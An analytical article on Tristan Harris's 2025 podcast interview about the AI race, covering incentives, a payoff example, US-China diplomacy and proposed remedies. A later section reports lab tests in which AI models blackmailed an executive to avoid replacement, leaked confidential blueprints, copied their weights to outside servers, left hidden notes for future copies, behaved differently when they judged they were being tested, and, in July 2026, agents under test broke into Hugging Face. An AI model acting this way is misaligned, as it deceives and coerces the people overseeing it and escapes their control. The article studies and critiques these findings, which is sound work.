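# Tristan Harris's 2025 Diary of a CEO interview on the AI race

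## The interview, the speaker and the audience

On 27 November 2025, the British entrepreneur and investor Steven Bartlett released an interview with Tristan Harris on his podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*. The episode, titled "AI Expert: We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes! We Need To Start Protesting!", runs for 2 hours and 23 minutes. Harris is a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on software's effects on society. He argued that competition is pushing AI companies towards systems they cannot control, that people are already being harmed, and that little will change without a large public movement.

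Harris spends the first thirteen minutes on his career and social media, according to the timed chapters in the show's episode notes, The Diary Of A CEO's *AI Expert* (2025). He then explains what the companies are trying to build and, from about the seventeenth minute, why they hurry and what their leaders believe in private. Tests in which AI models resisted replacement come up at 39 minutes, China at 46, and robots and jobs from 48. After an hour and twenty minutes, Harris and Bartlett discuss AI companions (chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants), a teenager's death, and the delusions that some users develop. Most of the last forty minutes is about remedies. Near the end, Bartlett proposes protest and Harris agrees that "it's going to come to that", according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*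 (2025).

The "2 years" in the title is the low end of a range that Harris got from other people. Bartlett asked whether the companies would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people are paid for. Harris thought they would, but said it was unclear how long it would take and that most people in the industry expect it in two to ten years. Bartlett's team went further in the episode notes, promising to explain how AI "could trigger a global collapse by 2027" and how it will take 99% of jobs. Neither man makes either claim in the conversation. Three weeks later the team put the same two-year headline on an interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, *Creator of AI* (2025), which suggests that the headline reflects the show's usual style more than a forecast.

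### From Apture to the Center for Humane Technology

Harris came to the subject through his own product. As a computer science student at Stanford, he joined a fellowship that taught engineers to start companies and also trained the founders of Instagram. He later started Apture, which made a small widget that let website readers look up background without leaving the page. Harris thought of it as a tool for learning. He told Bartlett that the news publishers who installed it cared only about whether it kept people on their sites longer, because attention brought in revenue.

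Google bought Apture, and Harris joined the Gmail team. One day an engineer suggested that phones should buzz whenever an email arrived. Harris was struck by how casually a colleague could propose something that would interrupt dinner for a very large part of humanity, and he wrote a slide deck of more than 130 pages, "A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention". He sent it to about 50 friends for comment. The next day he saw that some 130 people had it open at once, and later that day about 500. Google made him a design ethicist to study how a company might shape people's attention responsibly. He dates all this to 2013.

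He later made the argument outside the company under the name Time Well Spent. In 2017 he presented it at Stanford, in *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, and at the TED conference, in *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day*. The Center for Humane Technology followed in 2018, as the host of How I Built This recounts in *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024). Its name comes from *The Humane Interface*, a book by Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple. Raskin's son Aza co-founded the Center with Harris.

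Tristan Harris became widely known through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary. The biography on his website puts its audience at over 100 million, while the Milken Institute, a think tank, gives a figure of over 150 million in its profile *Tristan Harris*. In 2023, he and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma", which extended the argument to the new chatbots. Harris told Bartlett that he had not thought AI was worth worrying about until the last two or three years.

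### The case against social media, and "first contact"

Harris carried over an argument about incentives. A platform funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay, so its managers track engagement, the time and attention that users give the product, and its engineers tune the feed to raise it. The feed then shows each person whatever keeps them looking. Someone who cannot put the phone down, sits alone with it all evening, or grows furious with the other political party counts as a success on the one measure the company watches. Nobody has to intend the harm, and Harris adds that his friends at Instagram began with a pleasant idea about sharing small moments of the day.

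This is why he thinks the future of a technology is partly predictable. A new invention could in principle go in any direction, but someone who knows what its makers get paid for can say which direction is likely. Harris (2017) made the same point about stated missions in *An Arms Race for Your Attention*. He advised looking at what a company is beholden to in order to learn its real goals, even if, like Facebook and Google, it might talk of making the world more open and connected.

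Harris's argument from incentives is a good guide to the direction in which a company will push, but a poorer guide to the size of the effect, because it doesn't show how hard users, courts, parents or the company's own fear of scandal will push back. He nevertheless makes very large claims in the interview, saying that the feeds were enough to "wreck and break democracy" and to produce the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime. Researchers have to settle those causal claims with data on users, not by reasoning from incentives. His record as a forecaster also deserves a closer look than his introductions usually give it. The 2017 talks show him making the attention argument in public well before the documentary. The title of the 2013 deck is about distraction. The longer list he gave Bartlett, which includes loneliness, polarisation and the loss of a shared reality, is his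 2025 description of what was obvious to him then.

Harris calls the social media feed humanity's "first contact" with AI, a phrase from "The AI Dilemma". When someone swipes to the next video on TikTok, a very large computer system uses what billions of other people have watched to predict which clip is most likely to keep this viewer scrolling. This is narrow AI, AI that does one kind of task, and Harris calls it misaligned because its target, more scrolling, differs from what is good for its users. He says most of them did not notice they were using an AI because everyone called it social media. The second contact is with ChatGPT and its successors, which work in language. Since law, computer code and religious texts are all language, Harris thinks these systems can reach into far more of life than a feed could. He reasons that if such a simple system did so much damage, everybody should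 worry about a much more capable one that companies build under the same commercial pressure.

The history of social media is decent evidence that companies will release a harmful product when it is profitable, but it is little help in judging whether they will lose control of one. Harris says that the feed "went rogue", but on his own account it optimized for the target its owners chose, and the fault lay in that target. Much of the rest of the interview is about AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, which the analogy doesn't cover.

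Harris also uses the distinction between narrow and general AI when he proposes remedies. Paraphrasing the companies' mission statements, he told Bartlett that they are racing to replace all human economic labour, starting with mental labour, rather than to give people a chatbot. Such general AI would differ from advances in a single field. A discovery in rocketry does not advance medicine, but a machine that can think through problems in any field would speed up all of them at once. Harris would instead build narrow AI for teaching, farming and manufacturing. But the feed was also narrow, and he says it did enormous harm, so being narrow is not enough to make AI safe. Harris seems to recognise this, because he attaches conditions to his examples. The tutor he wants helps with homework and does not pose as the child's best friend or therapist.

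### How many people it reached

The audience was large, though the reliable figures cover the whole show, not the Harris episode alone. According to *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (2026), a press release from Bartlett's production company carried by the trade newsletter Podnews, the YouTube channel had about 14.2 million subscribers on 29 December 2025, a month after the Harris interview. By 1 November 2026 it had 21.3 million, just ahead of Joe Rogan's. The channel drew about 399 million views in the first ten months of 2025 and more than a billion in the same months of 2026. Podscribe, a firm that ranks podcasts, estimated an average of 3.3 million downloads and views per episode in March 2026. That average may overstate the audience for a typical 2025 episode, since the channel was smaller then.

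Both men encouraged viewers to share the interview. Harris asked them to send it to the ten most powerful people they knew, and to ask those people to do the same. Bartlett then offered every viewer a personal link that would count how many others watched through it, with merchandise and diaries for those who spread the interview fastest. This offer sits oddly with the start of the conversation, which was about the damage done by measuring attention. The prizes would also account for part of any view count.

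Press coverage mostly repeated Harris's message. In February 2026, *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026) retold the interview for Fortune, adding layoff figures and some account of US regulation but no critic. The headline is closer to the show's promotional notes than to anything Harris said. The article also changed the meaning of one quotation. Angelo reports Harris as predicting that the AI build-out could hinder growth "unless there's a massive political backlash". In the interview, those words follow a remark that the United States will probably make little political progress in the next couple of years towards steering AI on to a different path.

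*Tristan Harris Interview on AI Safety by Steven Bartlett*, a post on LessWrong, a forum read by many AI-safety researchers, said the interview probably held nothing new for anyone familiar with the field. The post recommended sharing it with friends, family and policymakers because Harris had earned public trust through his work on social media and could credibly pass on insiders' views. These are reasons to think the interview could persuade people, but they don't show whether its particular claims are accurate.

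Harris appeared on Kara Swisher's podcast on 26 March 2026, in *Why the AI Race Is Leaving Humans Behind with Tristan Harris* (2026). *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which he appears, opened in cinemas the next day. On 30 March he discussed the Pentagon's use of AI on American public radio with Inskeep (2026), in *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence*. Bartlett also interviewed others who warned about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, had been a guest in June 2025, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell appeared a week after Harris, in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo appeared in July 2026.

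In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast, and in September 73% told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These polls cannot show how much Harris's interview, one of many, contributed to these views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points to other influences on opinion, such as fears about electricity bills and opposition to data centres, which became a majority view in February and March 2026. He was explaining why a resignation post by Jacob Coxon of the AI company Anthropic passed 100 million views within days, when Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Drawing on work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, he also cautions that a belief can come to seem more plausible simply because people keep meeting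 it, whether or not it is true. The same caution applies to Harris, whose claims are not made more likely to be true by the size of his audience.

### Bartlett as interviewer

Bartlett's objections are nearly always about whether anything can be done. He points out that governments knew about global warming for decades and that the economic incentives won anyway. He observes that the makers of military drones can promise to save soldiers' lives today, while the danger of escalation sounds philosophical. When Harris doubts that AI companies would ever share their wealth, Bartlett suggests taxing them. He hardly argues with Harris's diagnosis. When Harris asks whether he disagrees, Bartlett says no and explains that he has been trying to play devil's advocate as much as he can.

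Bartlett tells Harris that he invests in the benefits of AI and lives in a "weird state of contradiction". His profile on X, which the analytics site SuperX reproduces, lists the AI chip company Groq and the AI coding companies Lovable and Replit among his holdings. He also says that he has been inviting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for two years without success. (The Singju Post's transcript, which swaps the speakers' names in many places, gives this line to Harris.) Bartlett guesses that Altman or his staff do not want this conversation, and Harris supposes that Altman has no good answer about where it all leads.

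The two-and-a-half-hour interview features no one who builds AI systems and no one who thinks Harris is wrong about them. The show later hosted a different kind of doubter, the AI sceptic Ed Zitron, whom Podnews' *Bartlett beats Rogan for most subscribed video podcast* (2026) lists among its recent guests. By October 2026 an independent team was checking the facts in every episode, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Steven Bartlett started ‘The Diary of a CEO’ with a $100 microphone*, after Bartlett faced questions about a BBC investigation into health claims on his show.

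A sceptical interviewer would have helped most with the private stories. Harris says he has heard of a co-founder of a leading AI company who would accept a 20% chance of everyone's death for an 80% chance of utopia. Bartlett replies that this is almost word for word what a friend told him about a talk with the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". Both men have the story second-hand and neither names the founder, so a listener cannot tell whether Bartlett's account confirms Harris's or comes from the same conversation.

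## Why Harris says companies race, and whether rivals could agree to stop

Harris's main argument doesn't depend on the private stories. An AGI that can do any mental work could run a supply chain, design drugs and out-think an enemy's generals, so it would give its owner an economic, scientific and military advantage. Harris adds that company leaders expect whoever gets there first to keep the lead permanently. If they are right, almost anything a company might sacrifice by hurrying looks small compared with coming second. A leader who fears living forever under a rival's AI will accept job losses, higher energy prices and weak security. Each leader also tends to think the rival has worse values, which gives even a conscientious one a reason to hurry. This creates a race dynamic, in which each competitor is less cautious because it expects the others to be. The argument doesn't assume that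 the leaders are malicious, and when Bartlett asks about Sam Altman, Harris replies that all these people care about humanity on some level.

### The finish line, and how near it is

The hope of a permanent lead rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris explains that people at a company like OpenAI currently read the latest papers, think of a possible improvement, write the code and run an experiment to see whether the model gets better. Once AI can do all of that, the company can copy its artificial researcher. Harris imagines 100 million copies working together to build a better researcher, which the company then copies too. He says AI speeds up its own development, unlike nuclear weapons, which do not invent better nuclear weapons. He thinks this is why the companies work so hard on AI's programming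 ability.

The idea of 100 million copied researchers makes a permanent lead sound too easy to gain. Copying a researcher does not copy the chips needed to test its ideas, and if chips are the bottleneck, most of the copies will have to wait to use them. Leads in AI have also been short so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed the first model of that kind. A lead would become permanent only if self-improvement moved a company ahead faster than rivals could catch up through imitation, theft and hiring its staff. But leaders who believe a permanent lead is possible have enough reason to race, even if they are wrong.

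AI is already doing a growing share of the research. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI does more of the work. She also quotes Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over recursive self-improvement if nothing constrains it.

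METR's finding makes the early end of Harris's range, which runs from November 2027 to November 2035, look more plausible than it did when he gave it. Forecasters outside the companies already disagreed about the date before Harris spoke. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The same month the researcher Ege Erdil argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the wait would probably last decades, well beyond the ten years that most of Harris's insiders gave "at the latest". Some serious forecasters therefore thought the "2 years" in Bartlett's title was plausible, while others rejected it.

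### Do incentives settle the outcome?

Harris is sure where the race leads because of a saying from Charlie Munger, Warren Buffett's business partner: show me the incentive and I will show you the outcome. He says the AI companies' incentive is to win the race by taking every shortcut and neglecting safety research and security.

Companies do have reasons to be cautious, though. Anthropic itself ran and published the blackmail tests that Harris cites against its model, which would be odd for a company that cared only about arriving first. Part of the reason is that a reputation for caution helps a company hire scarce staff. Harris remarks that safety researchers who leave OpenAI tend to end up at Anthropic. Lawsuits matter too. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion, and to change its products for under-age users, to settle claims by prosecutors in 47 states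 that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harm children. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, responded that society cannot rely on fines and litigation after the harm has happened.

The settlement partly supports Harris's view. The larger sum is about a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue, and it came 13 years after his slide deck at Google. A penalty that slow would do little in a race that might end in 2027. But the settlement also shows that "incentive" has to include fines, reputation and employees' opinions. With that wider meaning, Munger's rule is still true but predicts much less, because someone has to work out which incentive is strongest. Harris needs the wider meaning too, because he wants liability laws that make companies pay for the harms they cause, and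 those laws would be useless if companies responded only to the prize.

### A race with invented numbers

Suppose two firms must each decide whether to race or hold back. The payoffs are invented. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. But if one or both race, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0.

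If its rival holds back, a firm can expect a payoff of 4(1 − *p*) from racing and 3 from holding back, so holding back is better when *p* is above 25%. The table shows a firm's expected payoff at three levels of risk.

| Risk if anyone races | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 3 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

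At 20%, each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.6 when they could have had 3. Promising not to race won't help, because each firm gains by breaking its promise, so they would need somebody to punish cheating.

At a 30% risk, a firm will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but it will race if it expects its rival to race, since 1.4 is better than 0.7. Both situations are stable, so two firms that are already racing need an agreement to stop. Each firm also has to be about 78% sure that the other will hold back before holding back becomes its better choice. At a 50% risk, it only has to be a third sure.

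Harris put the same idea more simply in October 2026. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the race changes" once people fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to each other. Roughly this happens in the example when the risk reaches 25%. But fear alone doesn't stop the race, because the outcome where both sides race stays stable at every level of risk short of certainty.

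He also suspects that some leaders fear the worst case less than other people do. Nobody wants to have started a nuclear war, he told Bartlett, but a chief executive whose AI wiped out humanity could still think of himself as the one who "built the digital God" that replaced it. If such a leader values catastrophe at 1 rather than 0, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*. The threshold then rises from 25% to 33%, so at a 30% risk he would race even against a rival he trusted completely.

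### Trapped leaders and willing gamblers

The evidence that real leaders think like this is thin. The story of the co-founder who would accept a 20% risk of extinction is second-hand. Harris also reads out a friend's summary of interviews with people at the top of AI companies. According to the summary, they find it thrilling to "start an exciting fire" and expect to die either way. The summary describes a single attitude for an unknown number of people, so a listener cannot tell how many of them share it.

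Harris's claim that leaders say one thing in private and another in public was too strong in 2025 and is weaker now, because the size of the risk was never much of a secret. In 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going very badly, and Harris notes that Elon Musk gave the co-founder's figure on Joe Rogan's podcast. Public warnings have since become blunter. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, on "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover in the next six to twelve months. She also quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch, in which the company warned that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

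The co-founder story adds a willingness to take the bet, which fits badly with the race argument. As Harris tells it, nobody asked the man about rivals, and he said he would accelerate. Somebody like that would go ahead even if all his competitors stopped. Bartlett's billionaire friend describes a different sort of leader, who thinks the risk is well above 5% but feels caught in a race. An agreement between companies would free that leader to stop, but only a law could stop someone like the co-founder. Harris treats the two stories as describing the same situation, and second-hand reports can't show which kind of leader is more common.

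### "China will build it anyway"

Bartlett raises the usual objection to slowing down: China would reach AGI first and the United States would become its "lapdog". Harris answers that people accept that the AI now being built is uncontrollable, but then worry that China will build a controllable one. He argues that China would be building the same uncontrollable AI, which the Communist Party wants no more than Americans do, because it cares above all about survival and control. He also cites a New York Times article in which Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu write that China concentrates on narrow, practical uses of AI.

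This is a good reply to someone who agrees that nobody can control AGI, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks control is difficult but achievable, especially by careful people like themselves. In the invented example, a firm that puts the risk from its own racing at 10% expects 3.6 from racing alone, whatever it thinks of its rival's competence. Both firms can believe their own risk is that low. Something similar happened in Harris's own history of the industry, where each new company meant to be the safe one but made the race faster. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google to build AI safely, and Amodei left to start Anthropic because he did not trust OpenAI.

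The US government still reasons this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even an offer to negotiate can look like a move in the race. When Washington sought talks in the summer, Chinese state media and commentators said it was acting out of fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported.

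### How good are the precedents?

Harris lists several cases in which countries restrained themselves. His favourite is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty worked, and every member of the United Nations has joined it, but Harris is early in calling the damage basically reversed, since scientists expect the hole over Antarctica to last until the 2060s. The phase-out also cost relatively little, because refrigerants were a small part of the economy and firms such as DuPont could sell substitutes. Harris offers narrow AI as the substitute for AGI, but a company that hopes to own the world economy is unlikely to be satisfied with selling narrow products such as tutoring software.

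Countries gave up even less when they banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. The protocol covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, and armies can still use lasers for many other purposes. The US and China also gave up little in their understanding on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is narrower than Harris's claim that the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, because it leaves room for AI elsewhere in the system.

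Bartlett offers climate change as a counterexample, and Harris mostly concedes the point. He says limits are harder to agree on the more central a technology is to a country's economy, and that AI will be harder than oil because it also brings military and scientific power. He calls it "the hardest coordination challenge that we will ever face". By that standard, the precedents he cites that required the least economic sacrifice are weak evidence about AI.

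Nuclear arms control is a closer match, since the rivals badly wanted the weapons but still accepted limits. Harris gets some of the history wrong. He credits *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, with helping to bring about the first arms control talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and mentions its broadcast in the Soviet Union. Americans saw the film in 1983, and Reagan wrote in his diary that it had depressed him. But Soviet television showed it only in 1987, two years after the two leaders began meeting, and the superpowers had been signing arms control treaties since the 1960s. The film may have changed Reagan's mood, but the treaties also needed ways to count missiles, and Harris is right to stress that nobody foresaw satellite and seismic monitoring at the start.

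Harris presents the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan as cooperation during a shooting war, but the two countries signed it in peacetime, in 1960. The treaty then survived several wars, but India suspended its participation in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. Harris did not mention the suspension in the interview seven months later.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

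At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for it. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

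Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

Harris was right that rivals competing over trade and technology would discuss the dangers, but they have not agreed to build anything more slowly. An incident channel does not change the incentives to race. Shared testing might do more over time, because two governments that see their models fail the same tests would find it harder to believe that only the other side's AI is dangerous.

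### The remedies, and the critics who distrust them

Domestically, Harris wants people to protest and to vote only for politicians who treat AI as a top issue. He also wants mandatory safety testing, common transparency rules, liability for harm, and protection for whistleblowers who would otherwise lose their stock options. Internationally, he wants governments to monitor advanced chips as they monitor uranium, perhaps with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets one side prove a fact about its computers without revealing other information. Monitoring addresses the problem of trust in the invented example because each firm or country could check on its rival instead of guessing. Monitoring will get harder if engineers learn to build equally capable systems with fewer chips.

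Some of what Harris asked for already existed. In September 2025, California passed a law that required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and that protected whistleblowers. The European Union's AI Act had required makers of the most capable general models to test them since August 2025, so Harris's remark that companies did not have to test was true only of American federal law.

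The main American step since then is a set of voluntary safety standards, which the heads or senior executives of several AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, 2026). Trump promised there that "we're going to keep our lead". Harris had asked for common safety standards, but companies can leave a voluntary agreement, and they are most tempted to leave when a rival pulls ahead. The US Commerce Department also tightened chip restrictions on China in November. Those rules are meant to keep China behind, whereas Harris wants monitoring that both countries would accept. His call for a treaty has at least reached national politics. TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026) appeared beside a video of Senator Bernie Sanders urging Trump and Xi to ban superintelligence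 together.

By then company leaders were themselves calling for regulation. Harris told TMZ that new evidence and tests had frightened them. But Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Goodman's programme that the companies advertise "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing law. She thinks the talk of existential risk is overblown and calls the outcome "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant for it. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before casts some doubt on her low opinion of the systems. Her legal point doesn't depend on that opinion, since a court can hold a company liable for a powerful product as well as for a shoddy one.

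In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout says the companies are requesting immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal override of state laws. The request for immunity fits both explanations. Competitors who agree to slow down together may well break competition law, so frightened leaders would need an exemption just as a cartel would. Fear is a weaker explanation for the override of state laws, which would remove rules like California's without slowing anyone down.

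Critics of the companies also disagree about what should replace self-regulation. Gebru wants existing laws enforced. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the US government already relies too much on laws written for other industries, and that Congress should create a new expert agency. Existing law can already be used to punish a company for harming a particular person, but it does much less to restrain the race itself, because the worst outcome would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

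## What tests and incidents show about losing control of AI

Harris's reply about China, and much of his case for a treaty, rests on the claim that nobody can control the AI that companies are now building. He supports this claim with laboratory results. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says that Anthropic tested all the leading models and that they resort to blackmail "between 79 and 96% of the time" when they face replacement. He also says that a model will copy its own code to another computer when it learns it will be replaced, that models notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that they leave themselves messages that humans could never see. He concludes that AI, unlike other technologies, is uncontrollable.

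### The blackmail test

The percentages come from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study of 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an agent that reads all of a fictional company's email and can send messages without human approval. In the main version, the instructions gave Alex the goal of serving American interests. The emails then showed that the company was adopting a more global strategy and would replace Alex later that day with a system that shared the new strategy. They also showed that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair.

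The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone, but they tried to rule out the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that anyone who replaced Johnson would make the same decision. The researchers also kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

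They then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. In one variant, the model had no assigned goal and the emails said its replacement had the same priorities, so only the threat remained. Another variant kept the conflict of goals but guaranteed that the model would stay in place. In that variant, the model had an opportunity to leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival company that shared the model's goal. The table shows how often each model misbehaved in 100 runs.

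| Model | Blackmail: threat and conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
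| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Harris's range matches a chart near the top of the study that shows one model from each of five companies. His figures for Claude and DeepSeek are right, but xAI's Grok, which he tentatively put at 96%, scored 80%. He is wrong that all the leading models blackmailed at these rates. Seven of the 16 fell below 79%, and four of those blackmailed in 15% of runs or fewer. Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail anyone until the researchers added to its prompt, which raised its rate to 12%. The average across all 16 models is about 62%.

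He also says that the model blackmails the executive to keep itself alive. That is a reasonable explanation for Claude Opus 4's behavior, since it resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs even when its replacement had the same goals. Anthropic suspects that bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up contributed. The explanation doesn't fit GPT-4.1, whose blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero once it had no goal of its own to defend. Every model also leaked the blueprints at least sometimes when its survival wasn't threatened. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run ended in a leak.

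The study shows that a model can choose blackmail without anyone suggesting it, sometimes after writing in its reasoning that this would be unethical. But it can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for a situation that would produce it. Anthropic had seen no such case outside the laboratory. It also warned that putting the affair and the replacement side by side may have nudged models into using both, since conspicuous details in a story are usually expected to matter.

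Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is still high.

Another change to the experiment supports Harris's claim about test awareness. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. In 500 runs, it decided it was in a test about 65% of the time and blackmailed in 6.5% of those runs. It decided the situation was real 21% of the time and blackmailed in 55.1% of those runs. Tests may therefore make a model look safer than it is. But just asking the question also seems to have cut blackmail sharply. Even if every undecided run had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the question. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not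 reflect what drives its behaviour.

### Copying and hidden notes

In experiments reported in December 2024, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave models a goal to pursue at all costs and let them find memos about their replacement. OpenAI's o1 model tried to copy itself in about 2% of these runs, though the files it could copy were dummies.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes similar behavior. In a few simulated cases, the model sent its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside server. It generally did so only when it found evidence that its developers were about to retrain it for something extremely harmful and an outside group had offered to keep the copy safe. In one case, the harmful purpose was weapons work for the Russian mercenary company Wagner. It was much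 easier to get the model to continue an escape that its instructions described as already under way, which Anthropic attributed to the model deferring too much to instructions.

Harris presents a rare result as typical. Replacement alone did not usually lead Claude Opus 4 to copy itself, and when it had the choice, the model strongly preferred to email decision-makers to plead its case. It resorted to blackmail when the testers left it no other way to improve its chances. In that earlier version of the blackmail test, it blackmailed in 84% of runs even when its replacement shared its values.

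The same system card is the likely source for the secret messages. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found it trying to write self-spreading malware, forging legal documents and leaving hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo had not seen such frequent deception in any earlier model and advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic said that most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that the early version obeyed harmful instructions far too readily, a fault that later training largely corrected. Anthropic still called the increase in deception over its previous model highly concerning.

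Harris goes further by calling the messages "steganographic encoding", or hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Apollo's testers found and read these notes, and thought none of the model's schemes would likely have worked.

### Newer models

Companies have since replaced all these models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and leak scenarios 48 times on four newer models and found neither blackmail nor leaking, although the response limit cut off some answers while the model was still refusing. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the sample is small and Anthropic had published the original scenarios, which may therefore have been in the newer models' training data. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios.

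Better training probably explains some of the change. Claude 4 was the first family of models that Anthropic checked for alignment during training, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). But other kinds of misconduct remain. The lead researcher on the blackmail study later looked for other failures, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers.

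Good scores on safety tests may also be weaker evidence of safety than they were. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model improved on earlier models on nearly every safety measure. It also reports that signs of test awareness were about 30% higher than in Claude Opus 4.6, though it attributes the rise mostly to how the newer model words its refusals.

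### The break-in at Hugging Face

When Harris spoke, the public evidence came almost entirely from simulations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve data as proof. The test's designers estimate that they unintentionally made 30–40% of the tasks impossible.

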